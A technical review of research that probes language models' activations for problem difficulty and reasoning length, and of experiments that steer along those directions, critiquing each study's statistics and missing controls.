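Their probe reads the activation at the start-of-thinking token, the last token before the model begins to reason. Its label is the number of reasoning tokens the model goes on to write. They fitted it with lasso regression, which minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where yᵢ is the number of reasoning tokens for problem i. The difference from ridge regression is that the penalty uses the absolute size of each weight instead of its square. In a simple case with uncorrelated entries, ridge might halve two weights of 5 and 0.5, giving 2.5 and 0.25. Lasso would subtract the same amount from both and stop at zero, giving perhaps 4 and 0. A lasso probe therefore ignores many of the activation's entries.

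Sheng and colleagues trained the probe on 90% of the MATH dataset and tested it on the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual length exceeded 0.8 across the models and tended to be higher in deeper layers. The correlation they highlight, 0.84, means the probe explains about 71% of the variation in length.

Without a reported text baseline, it is unclear how much of the length prediction requires the activations. MATH ranges from simple exercises to contest problems, and some of its topics need more writing than others. A word list predicted GPT-OSS-20B's success on MATH with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, and it might predict length well too.

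Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found much weaker signals beyond one dataset. They trained small non-linear probes on 12 tasks, using Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on those tasks. On most tasks, hidden states from the start of the reasoning gave unstable and often poor predictions of its total length.

Two tasks were exceptions because longer inputs produce longer reasoning in both. One asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a string, which the model answers by counting through the string. The other is about sums of subsequences. The probe did badly on a third task, in which the model must follow a chain of links between two points. The length of the reasoning there depends on the length of the path, which isn't obvious from the input.

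The two studies don't contradict each other outright. Xu and colleagues turned their mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and predicted the length of individual attempts, which varies by chance. Sheng and colleagues sampled eight attempts per problem, so their labels were less noisy if they averaged the lengths. Still, a high correlation on MATH could arise even if the activations encode only roughly what kind of problem it is, and not a plan for solving it.

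The length also depends partly on what happens after the prompt. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) examined the first word of the reasoning on GSM8K. Attempts that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer than those that began with "To" or "First". The difference persisted when the researchers made the model use each opening on every question, so the first word itself affects the length.

The number of tokens a model writes can also differ from the number it needs. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to predicting the number needed. It trained small neural networks on the hidden states of the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation to predict the chance of a correct answer at different token budgets. The best correlation was 0.742, at layer 16 of 28, whereas the length probes did best in later layers.

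### Four vectors with one starting point

To look for a direction behind the length signal, Sheng and colleagues turned to MATH's five difficulty levels. At each layer, they averaged the start-of-thinking activations for each level and subtracted the level 1 average from the other four:

rᵢ = mᵢ − m₁, for i = 2, 3, 4, 5

The four difference-in-means vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of around 0.99 in the layer where they agreed best. The vectors also grew longer from level 2 to level 5, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens each level required. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models use a single direction and that the distance along it sets the amount of reasoning.

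The cosines are weaker evidence than they look, because all four vectors subtract the same m₁. Suppose the five averages differed only at random, with no difficulty direction at all. Any two of the vectors would still share the −m₁ part, and their cosine would be about 0.5. If the level 1 average lay a distance a from a common centre, and the others lay a distance b from it in unrelated directions, the cosine would be

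a² / (a² + b²).

This reaches 0.99 when a is ten times b. It would be enough for Level 1 problems to be unusual in some way, such as having very short statements, while the other levels hardly differed from one another.

The growth in length is better evidence, but its strength depends on how large the growth is. Suppose the level 2 and level 3 vectors have a cosine of 0.99, and the level 2 vector has length 1. If the level 3 vector has length 1.5, the step from level 2 to level 3 has a cosine of 0.92 with the step from level 1 to level 2. If the level 3 vector has length 1.1, that cosine is only 0.50.

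Comparing the steps between adjacent levels would be a stricter test. If the level averages were random, the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 would have a cosine of about −0.5, because the level 2 average is added in one and subtracted in the other. The steps from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4 share no average, so their cosine would be near zero. High cosines would be hard to explain without a real common direction. Sheng and colleagues don't report this comparison. In their Llama results, the direction may change somewhat between levels, since at layer 31 the level 5 vector has cosines of 0.90 to 0.94 with the other vectors, which have cosines of 0.98 or more with each other.

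They also applied the length probe to the vectors and found that it mostly predicted positive numbers of tokens. This adds little, because for a linear probe w·rᵢ is exactly the average prediction for level i minus the average prediction for level 1. Harder levels have longer reasoning, so any probe that predicts length well must give a positive difference.

### Steering along the vector

For steering, Sheng and colleagues averaged the four vectors at each layer and added a multiple of the result to the activations:

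h′ = h + λr

They varied λ from −0.2 to 0.2 in steps of 0.05. Negative values shortened the reasoning on mathematics problems and generally lowered accuracy. Positive values lengthened it and sometimes raised accuracy a little. The final answer that followed the reasoning stayed about the same length.

A coefficient of 0.2 changes the activations more than it might seem, because they steered at every layer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation has 28 layers, and the residual stream carries each addition forward. If later layers didn't cancel them, the additions could sum to 5.6 steering vectors (28 × 0.2) by the end. The Llama distillation was more sensitive, and its published results use coefficients a tenth as large.

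They also steered at every token position, including the reasoning tokens, which limits what the experiment can show about planning. The vector comes from the moment before the model starts writing, but the intervention continues until the model stops. It would change the length even if the model planned nothing and only used this direction at each token to determine whether to continue. Steering only the prompt tokens would better test whether the amount of reasoning is set in advance.

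The appendix gives full results for GPQA-Diamond's science questions:

| | λ = −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, tokens | 1,022 | 5,251 | 6,998 | 7,876 | 8,380 |
| Accuracy | 5.7% | 22.3% | 33.9% | 40.2% | 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, tokens | 886 | 3,910 | 6,366 | 5,927 | 5,137 |
| Accuracy | 15.4% | 23.2% | 50.8% | 51.6% | 50.2% |
| QwQ-32B, tokens | 6,490 | 7,368 | 8,088 | 8,763 | 9,863 |
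| Accuracy | 48.4% | 59.4% | 60.6% | 60.2% | 55.9% |

The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. At λ = −0.2, the 7B and 14B models score far below that, which means they often fail to give a usable answer. Strong negative steering therefore damages these models as well as shortening their reasoning. The 14B model is an exception to the main finding, because steering in either direction shortens its reasoning, and the same happens on LiveCodeBench's program-writing problems.

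The Llama results suggest a similar problem at milder settings. On MATH500, a coefficient of −0.015 shortened the reasoning by only 2% but lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 80.0%. So the vector probably affects accuracy in some way other than by changing the length of the reasoning.

Longer reasoning isn't always better. On LiveCodeBench questions about what a program will output, steering at λ = −0.2 raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 8.7% to 26.3% and cut its token use by more than half. Sheng and colleagues found that this model tends to stop following its instructions in long responses, and that some responses get cut off.

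### How large are the gains?

With positive steering, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 50.4% to 55.0% on AIME 2024 and from 92.2% to 92.7% on MATH500. The AIME gain is 11 more correct attempts out of 240, from eight attempts at each of 30 problems. Across the five Qwen-based models, the average gain was 3.3 points on AIME and 0.4 on MATH500.

Sheng and colleagues give no rule for choosing the coefficient behind these gains. If they took the best of the four positive values for each test, chance alone would produce an apparent improvement. The best of four equally good settings would on average score about one standard error too high, which is up to 3.2 points on AIME and up to 0.6 points on MATH500. Choosing the coefficient this way could therefore account for most of the average gain on both tests.

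The results reported for every coefficient are more convincing. For the Llama distillation on MATH500, accuracy rises from 82.8% without steering to 83.4%, 84.0%, 84.9% and 84.5% at the four positive coefficients, with a standard error of at most 0.6. The 7B model's accuracy on GPQA also climbs fairly steadily. The largest gain is on the LiveCodeBench program-output questions, where the 32B distillation improves from 79.5% to 93.6% at λ = 0.15. However, the 14B distillation scores 91.0% there without steering, so the larger model may have been reasoning too briefly.

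None of these experiments includes a random vector of the same length as a control. It isn't enough that adding and subtracting the vector have opposite effects. For small pushes, nearly any vector that affects the length at all will lengthen the reasoning in one direction and shorten it in the other. What matters is whether the difficulty vector has a larger effect than random ones, and Sheng and colleagues don't test this. (Later experiments along a ridge probe's direction do include some controls.)

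Other vectors can also change how long a model reasons. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, found a region of activation space associated with finishing a solution, without using difficulty labels. Steering toward it shortened the reasoning and steering away lengthened it. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) steered R1-style models between quick and deep thinking. Steering one group of layers gave roughly linear control over length, while steering comparable groups had less effect, and steering too strongly degraded the language. Length is evidently easy to change, so a vector's effect on it is weak evidence that the vector represents difficulty.

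### The end-of-thinking token

A reasoning model stops reasoning when it writes an end-of-thinking token. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Sheng and colleagues found that negative steering raises the score of the end-of-thinking token and positive steering lowers it. Steering changed this score much more than it changed the scores of randomly chosen tokens or the token that ends the whole response.

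Small changes in this score can have large effects because the model has thousands of chances to stop. If it stopped with the same small probability p at every token, the average length would be 1/p tokens. Lowering the score by δ multiplies p by about e^(−δ), so the average length grows by a factor of about e^δ. For reasoning that averages 3,393 tokens, lowering the score by 0.1 would add about 360 tokens. In real models the probability isn't constant, since the score presumably jumps once they have an answer, but the same arithmetic applies wherever the model could easily either stop or continue.

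To test whether this score is the whole mechanism, Sheng and colleagues changed it directly, multiplying it by a constant and leaving the activations alone. These are the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500:

| End-of-thinking score | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 1,013 | 5,795 | 56.2% |
| Unchanged | 3,393 | 386 | 92.2% |
| Multiplied by 0.8 | 11,309 | 2 | 0% |

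In the other four models, doubling the score changed reasoning length by less than 4%, while multiplying it by 0.8 again reduced accuracy to almost zero. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the change in the score results from planning rather than causing it.

The test doesn't support that conclusion, because multiplying the score is a poor imitation of steering. If the score is 30 at a natural stopping point, multiplying it by 0.8 subtracts 6, which cuts the odds of stopping by a factor of about 400. Doubling it may do little, because the model would have stopped there anyway. Where the score is negative, doubling it makes stopping less likely. To compare the two fairly, one would add the same small amount to the score that steering adds, at the same positions, and check whether the reasoning lengths match.

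Steering may also act through the opening word. Of four words that Sheng and colleagues associate with reflection, the figure for "Alright" fell by 0.20 at λ = −0.2, while those for "Hmm", "Oh" and "Wait" changed by about 0.0001 or less. *Beyond the Opening* links "Alright", among other openings, to long reasoning. In one of Sheng and colleagues' examples, the 32-billion-parameter distillation adds up 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on to −100. Without steering, it begins with "Okay" and takes 2,253 tokens, checking the answer by several methods. With steering, it begins with "First" and finishes in a few sentences. Fixing the first word and steering only afterwards would show how much of the effect comes from the opening.

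### Length follows human difficulty

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B's output length with students' difficulty scores on E2H-AMC. Length rose with human difficulty at all three levels of reasoning effort, and the relationship was stronger at higher effort. They report that the model writes more on problems that students find hard even when it can solve them comfortably, which suggests that length does not reflect the model's own chance of failure.

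The plots are less specific than that claim, because they show length against human difficulty and length against success separately. Length also falls as success rises, so part of the trend could come from problems that are hard for both humans and the model. But the model solves 84% of these problems at high effort, so failures alone are unlikely to produce a rise across the whole range of human difficulty. The claim also fits Bao and colleagues' finding that models write longer solutions to problems that other models fail, even when their own answers are right.

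This makes sense if length mainly reflects how much work a solution takes. A problem with many routine steps needs a long solution even from a model that never makes a mistake, and it gives students more chances to make one. A probe for reasoning length may therefore have more in common with a probe for human difficulty than with one for the model's own failures.

Studies of human response times suggest a similar reading. Hu and Wang (2026) found in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the two GPT-OSS models write more on items that take people longer, and that this pattern is about equally strong at every effort setting. But greater length doesn't show that the extra reasoning is productive. Wang (2026) found in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* that on the same visual puzzle, models that failed tended to write more than models that succeeded, whereas people who succeeded had usually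 spent longer than those who failed.

### Updating the estimate during reasoning

A prediction made from the prompt alone can't account for lucky shortcuts or wrong turns later in the reasoning. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicts difficulty again after every reasoning step, treating each blank line as the end of a step. It measures difficulty as ln(1 + reasoning tokens left), rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

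If steps in the training data had between 0 and 16,000 tokens left, a step with 3,000 left would score 0.83, one with 100 would score 0.48, and one with 10 would score 0.25. About half of the scale covers the last 125 tokens. A ridge probe fitted to the steps of 600 MATH problems explains around 80% of the variation in this score on new problems. Much of the probe's accuracy could come from detecting that the model is about to finish, which is useful for controlling reasoning length but isn't what people usually mean by difficulty. *How Much is Left?* (2026) also reports a linear signal for the remaining length of a model's output.

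DyCon leaves the activations alone and lowers the scores of words that tend to introduce second thoughts, such as "wait". Let d be the predicted difficulty and m the amount by which a word's score exceeds the average over all tokens. The method subtracts

- (1 − d) × m when d is below a threshold, and
- (1 − d) × √m when d is at or above it.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and "wait" scores 16 above average. On a step with d = 0.25, the method subtracts 0.75 × 16 = 12, which practically bans the word. On a step with d = 0.75, it subtracts 0.25 × 4 = 1, which cuts the word's odds by a bit less than two thirds. The method therefore still lets the model second-guess itself while a lot of work remains, but discourages this near the end.

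This shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning on MATH500 by 19% with no change in accuracy (92.0%). On GSM8K, it shortened the reasoning by 28%, and accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.1%. On AIME 2024, the model used 16% fewer tokens and solved 53.3% of the problems instead of 50.0%, a difference of one problem. The probe also worked on other subjects without refitting. On GPQA-Diamond, the same model used 29% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.0%.

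To check that the predictions matter, Tu and colleagues replaced them with a fixed value, so that every step got the same treatment:

| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 92.0%, 3,955 tokens | 50.0%, 13,008 | 90.6%, 1,214 |
| DyCon | 92.0%, 3,216 tokens | 53.3%, 10,906 | 91.1%, 880 |
| Fixed value | 88.4%, 2,735 tokens | 33.3%, 7,738 | 89.1%, 798 |

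The fixed value does worse on all three tests, but it also cuts more tokens. A gentler fixed value that used about as many tokens as DyCon might have kept most of the accuracy. Comparing the two at equal token counts would show how much the probe contributes beyond discouraging second thoughts in general.

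## Steering along a difficulty direction, with and without controls

Sheng and colleagues steered with a difference in means. Other researchers have steered with the weights of a fitted probe, which tests more directly whether a model uses the quantity that the probe reads. A common version of the formula is

h′ = h + α·s·d

Here d is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, s is the standard deviation of the training activations along d, and α is the number of standard deviations by which the activation moves. A positive α moves the activation toward "hard" and a negative α moves it toward "easy".

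Steering along the difficulty direction always changes the probe's score, so the experiment is informative only if something else also changes, such as the answer's length or correctness.

A large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so a fair test compares d with random vectors of the same length. It can also use a vector orthogonal to d, which leaves the probe's score unchanged. In practice the two controls are nearly the same, because in 3,584 dimensions the cosine between d and a random vector is typically about 1/√3,584 ≈ 0.017. A random push three standard deviations long therefore moves the probe's score by only about 0.05 standard deviations.

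Random vectors are also a fairly easy control to beat. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most others, and pushing a model's activations along those others may have little effect. A tougher control would be a vector that captures a real difference between problems but has little to do with difficulty, such as the average activation on geometry problems minus the average on algebra problems. None of the experiments on difficulty steering includes such a control.

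The effect should also grow steadily with α and reverse when α changes sign. Seeing this pattern requires testing more than two or three values of α. The effect should appear in several models, because a vector can have an effect that is peculiar to one model.

### Toward "easy" in a small mathematics model

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the ridge direction they had fitted to students' AMC scores. They varied the steering strength α from −3 to 3 and measured accuracy on MATH500. Pushing toward "easy" raised accuracy on problems of every predicted difficulty, with the largest gains at α = −3. It also shortened the answers and made the model write more Python. Pushing toward "hard" lengthened the answers and lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except at α = 1, where accuracy on hard problems rose.

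One of the paper's examples is to find the possible values of n, given n positive numbers whose sum is 96, whose squares sum to 144 and whose cubes sum to 216. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, 144² can be at most 96 × 216. Both equal 20,736, which is possible only if all the numbers are equal, so each is 144/96 = 1.5 and n is 96/1.5 = 64. Without steering and at α = 3, the model repeated a fragment of a word until it reached its output limit. At α = −3, it named the right inequality, wrote some Python and answered 64.

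Lugoloobi and Russell describe the repetition as hallucination and suggest that the difficulty representation may be functionally important for mathematical reasoning. But the vector may simply stop the model from getting stuck in repetition. The model is a base model with no instruction tuning, and Duan's comparison of reinforcement learning checkpoints found that many of its attempts never reach a final answer in the required format. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 64.7% of MATH500. If a third of its failures were loops, and it solved half of those problems when it stopped looping, accuracy would rise by about 6 points without any change in how the model handles difficulty.

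Alternatively, the vector may mainly switch the model to writing code. The paper doesn't mention running the programs, so any benefit would have to come from setting out the solution as code. Lugoloobi and Russell point out that GRPO also increases the amount of code, and suggest that steering and training share a mechanism. But both could simply increase the use of a format that happens to suit this model.

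These explanations would be easy to test. Comparing accuracy only on problems where the unsteered model finished its answer would remove the effect of the loops. Prompting the model for Python would show how much of the gain comes from code. Steering with random vectors would show whether any disturbance ends the repetition. The failure at α = 3 suggests that it doesn't, but that evidence comes from a single problem. The paper reports none of these comparisons and acknowledges that the effect may be specific to this model.

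Steering toward "hard" lengthened the output in both cases, but it sometimes raised accuracy in the reasoning models Sheng and colleagues studied and mostly lowered it in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. One likely reason is that a reasoning model can use the extra tokens to check its work, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may repeat itself instead.

### Turning attention heads up and down

Lee and colleagues scaled the outputs of attention heads instead of adding a vector. They used the eight heads they had found in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four of which push the activation toward "easy" on hard problems and four toward "hard". To raise the difficulty reading, they multiplied the outputs of the "easy" heads by 0.1 and those of the "hard" heads by 2. To lower it, they did the reverse.

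The probe's average reading for level 3 problems rose from 2.7 to 3.8 in the first case and fell to 1.6 in the second. For level 9 problems, it went from 9.6 to 10.2 and 7.1, respectively. Lee and colleagues describe this as causal evidence that the heads specialise in perceiving difficulty. But they had chosen the heads for their effect on this probe, which reads the same layer, so the result mostly follows from arithmetic. If one head adds 0.8 to the score and another subtracts 0.5, doubling the first and cutting the second to a tenth must add 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25, apart from any change in the feed-forward block that follows.

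The effect on length is more informative. Raising the reading made the answers shorter, from 809 to 692 tokens at level 3 and from 1,060 to 1,015 at level 5. These results fit poorly with Lee and colleagues' suggestion that the model gives up early on problems that seem too hard. The raised reading for level 3 problems, 3.8, lies between the normal readings for level 4 (3.5) and level 5 (5.0), where the model normally writes 1,108 and 1,060 tokens. If the intervention had made the model treat level 3 problems like those, its answers should have become longer.

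Lee and colleagues also ran a stricter test on three models. They selected the heads on one set of problems and measured the effect on another, using a second probe that they had not used for the selection. For comparison, they scaled randomly chosen heads, and heads whose outputs were about as large as those of the selected heads.

| Change in the second probe's reading | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
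|---|---|---|---|
| Toward easy, selected heads | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| Toward easy, random heads | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |
| Toward easy, heads of similar size | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
| Toward hard, selected heads | −0.045 | +0.379 | +0.003 |
| Toward hard, random heads | −0.139 | +0.039 | −0.082 |
| Toward hard, heads of similar size | +0.064 | +0.833 | −0.030 |

For the push toward "easy" in the R1 distillation and in Llama, the controls have much weaker effects than the selected heads, or opposite ones. The paper claims this pattern in general, but the table as a whole does not show it. In Qwen, random heads lowered the reading by 0.37 and the selected heads by only 0.14, and the push toward "hard" also lowered it slightly. In the R1 distillation, heads similar in size to the selected ones raised the reading in both conditions, so disturbing heads that large may raise it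 whichever way they are scaled.

The shift of 0.14 in Qwen is also far smaller than the shifts of 1.1 to 2.5 in the first experiment. If both experiments used the same scaling factors, most of the original effect depended on measuring it with the probe used to pick the heads.

The selected heads seem to affect answer length. Pushing toward "hard" made Llama's answers 267 tokens longer than with no intervention and 365 tokens longer than with random heads scaled. Pushing toward "easy" made Qwen's answers 108 tokens shorter than with no intervention and 90 tokens shorter than with random heads scaled. In the R1 distillation, both pushes gave shorter answers than scaling heads of similar size, by 101 tokens toward "hard" and 49 toward "easy". Lee and colleagues list nine of the 18 possible comparisons, all with p below 0.01, so the other nine effects were presumably weaker.

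The Llama results fit their account best, although Llama's pattern of heads was the weakest. Even so, answer length and the difficulty reading don't change together in Llama. The push that added 267 tokens changed the second probe's reading by 0.003, and no length effect is listed for the push that lowered the reading by 0.273. In Qwen, the random heads lowered the reading more than the selected heads did, but the selected heads shortened the answers more. The heads probably influence length through something other than what the probe measures.

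### A null result with controls

Gjølbye and colleagues compared steering along a ridge probe's direction with steering along random and orthogonal vectors of equal size, using R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on Codeforces programming problems. They fitted the probe to pooled-model difficulty, using hidden states from the middle of the model's reasoning. Before fitting it, they removed everything that length could predict in both the states and the labels. They then added the vector at one layer for every reasoning token, at nine values of α.

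They measured reasoning length and how directly the model moved through activation space. Directness is the straight-line distance between the first and last hidden states divided by the total distance travelled. In this model, harder programming problems have more direct paths after a correction for length, with a correlation between 0.45 and 0.48 depending on the layer. If the model used the difficulty direction to produce this pattern, steering along that direction should change the correlation.

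These are the results at five of the nine settings, with the correlation first and the average length in tokens second:

| α | Ridge direction | Random vector | Orthogonal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.42; 39,490 | 0.35; 40,248 | 0.44; 38,197 |
| −1 | 0.38; 39,118 | 0.42; 40,468 | 0.41; 41,226 |
| 0 | 0.53; 39,279 | 0.37; 40,531 | 0.32; 38,894 |
| +1 | 0.46; 38,338 | 0.38; 40,906 | 0.34; 40,140 |
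| +3 | 0.36; 39,942 | 0.32; 40,188 | 0.45; 39,632 |

At α = 0 the researchers added nothing in any of the three columns, so the differences in that row are due to chance. The correlation in that row runs from 0.32 to 0.53, and the lengths differ by 4%. These differences are as large as any the ridge direction produced. A straight line fitted to all nine ridge lengths falls by about 85 tokens per unit of α, with a standard error of about 125, so an effect on length of more than 1% per standard deviation is unlikely.

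The reported lengths are hard to reconcile with the paper's limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The steering runs may have had a higher limit, or the figures may count something else. If many runs ended at a limit, no vector could have made them much longer, though one could have made them shorter.

Gjølbye and colleagues also tried removing the difficulty information. Subtracting an activation's component along d gives

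h′ = h − (h·d)d

which is the same for any two activations that differ only along d. Deleting this one direction left the correlation between difficulty and directness unchanged to within 0.03% in the R1 distillation. They then fitted a new probe to what remained, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could explain 2% of the variation in difficulty. On Codeforces this took three rounds, and the correlation went from 0.4829 to 0.4828. On MATH it took six rounds, and the correlation went from 0.1734 to 0.1737.

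These deletions provide little evidence about what the model uses, because the researchers made them in recorded activations after the model had finished writing, when they could not affect anything it computed. The deletions were also unlikely to alter the geometry. If a path's movement were spread evenly over 3,584 dimensions, removing six of them would shorten every distance by about 0.08%, and the ratio that defines directness would stay the same.

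The paper concludes that its four tests, taken together, are inconsistent with a causal role for the direction, though the fourth, a statistical mediation analysis, gave estimates too unstable to use. Only the steering test intervened on the running model, so the conclusion rests mainly on one direction at one layer of one model.

### Steering toward correct answers

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader search for vectors that improve a model's chance of success, which is closely related to difficulty. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters on a number puzzle. Given six numbers, such as 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, the model has to reach a target such as 425 by arithmetic. It writes out each step and can go back when an approach fails. It solved 71% of new puzzles.

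A probe on the model's activations predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution. Nwadike and colleagues then made steering vectors from the probe's weights, from a difference in means, and by directly training a vector to make a correct final answer more likely while the model stayed fixed. They tested 236 settings in all, varying the place, strength and frequency of steering.

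None of the steering vectors gave a consistent improvement. On 256 test puzzles, steering attention heads with the best difference-in-means setting corrected five wrong answers and spoiled four correct ones, while the best trained vector corrected five and spoiled three. Applying the probe's weights to all 22 heads considered corrected three and spoiled seven. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The vectors also changed the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked.

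So few answers changed that the experiment can't exclude a gain of two or three percentage points, but it does make a large gain unlikely, at least in this model. The trained vector also failed, which suggests that the problem isn't just that probes find the wrong direction. But Nwadike and colleagues trained that vector to produce a right answer after the steps the model had originally written, including wrong ones, whereas in the test the model wrote new steps. The vector may therefore help the model write the answer but not search for it.

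The puzzle also shows why a signal that can be read from activations may not be useful for steering. If the model has only 10 and 450 left, no operation on them can make 425. An activation may encode this, but steering it toward "still solvable" doesn't change the numbers. Similarly, steering an activation toward "easy" doesn't make the problem easier, so it can help only if it changes the model's approach.

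### Two directions in two dimensions

The three kinds of vector also pointed in different directions. In the residual stream, the trained vector had hardly more in common with the other two than a random vector would. Even the probe's weights and the difference in means can disagree when they come from the same data. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, sets out the relationship for linear discriminant analysis, a classifier whose weights satisfy

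w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_hard − μ_easy)

The μs are the average activations of the two groups. Σ is the covariance matrix within a group, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. An ordinary linear regression on easy/hard labels gives the same direction.

Suppose activations have two entries, and the average for hard problems exceeds the average for easy ones by (2, 1). Within each group, both entries have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so they tend to rise and fall together. Then

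Σ⁻¹(2, 1) = (1/9) × (5×2 − 4×1, −4×2 + 5×1) = (6, −3)/9

which points the same way as (2, −1). Hard problems have a *higher* second entry on average, yet the probe gives that entry a *negative* weight. A high first entry could mean that a problem is hard, or it could come from variation that both entries share. Subtracting the second entry cancels some of the shared part.

The cosine between (2, 1) and (2, −1) is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. Now suppose the amount a model writes depends on h₁ + 2h₂. Adding each vector once has these effects:

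| Vector | AUROC as a probe | Change in h₁ + 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (2, 1) | 0.71 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Regression weights, (2, −1) | 0.76 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

(The AUROCs assume normal distributions.) The regression weights are the better probe, but steering with them doesn't change length. The weights and the difference in means would point in the same direction if the entries varied equally and independently within each group. A ridge penalty also brings their directions closer, because it adds a constant to the diagonal of Σ. With a constant of 4, the weights become proportional to (14, 1), and their cosine with the difference in means rises to 0.92. Multiplying the unpenalised weights by Σ gives back the difference in means, Σ(2, −1) = (6, 3).

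This doesn't make the difference in means a reliable steering vector. Earlier work that Braun reviews found that such vectors often have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. Across 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose two groups of activations overlapped less along the difference in means. A ridge probe with a high ρ doesn't guarantee that hard and easy problems are well separated along the difference in means, so anyone planning to steer should check that separation too.

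### Why length steering worked in the same model

Sheng and colleagues changed the reasoning length of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model in which Gjølbye and colleagues found no effect. Their experiments differ in almost every respect except the model:

| | Sheng and colleagues | Gjølbye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | Difference in means | Ridge weights |
| Labels | MATH levels | Pooled-model difficulty, with length removed |
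| Source of activations | Last token before reasoning | During reasoning |
| Where they added it | Every layer and token | One layer, reasoning tokens only |
| Equal-sized control vectors | None | Random and orthogonal |

Sheng and colleagues' vector came from mathematics problems but also changed output length on programming problems, so the type of problem doesn't explain the effect. On LiveCodeBench's program-writing problems, the model averaged 8,964 tokens without steering, 1,905 at λ = −0.2 and 10,233 at λ = 0.2. At half that strength, length changed by only about 7% in either direction. The setting that shortened outputs most, λ = −0.2, also pushed the same model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond far below chance.

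Removing length from the ridge probe probably matters more. Harder MATH levels need longer solutions, so a difference in means between levels includes whatever in the activations correlates with length. Gjølbye and colleagues removed that part before fitting their probe. This was sensible, since they wanted to study difficulty apart from length, but it makes it less surprising that steering with the resulting vector doesn't change length.

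The pushes also differed in size. Sheng and colleagues' additions could build up over 28 layers, while Gjølbye and colleagues added theirs at one. Their push of three standard deviations is smaller than it sounds, because they measured the spread after averaging activations over several runs and removing length, which leaves less variation than there ordinarily is between individual tokens. Regression weights also tend to point in directions where activations vary little. In the two-dimensional example, the standard deviation within a group is 1.3 along the regression weights and 2.9 along the difference in means, so the same α gives a push less than half as long along the regression weights.

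Random and orthogonal vectors help distinguish a specific effect from a general disturbance, but if they and the ridge direction all do nothing, the push may have been too weak. To rule this out, one could add a vector that is known to work, such as Sheng and colleagues', at the same single layer and scaled to the same length as the ridge direction. If that vector changed the reasoning length and the ridge direction still didn't, the null result would be due to the direction and not the size of the push. If neither did, the null result would provide little evidence about difficulty.

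The reverse experiment, which is just as necessary, would add random vectors and a topic vector at every layer and token, at the strengths Sheng and colleagues used, to measure how much of their effect depends on difficulty.
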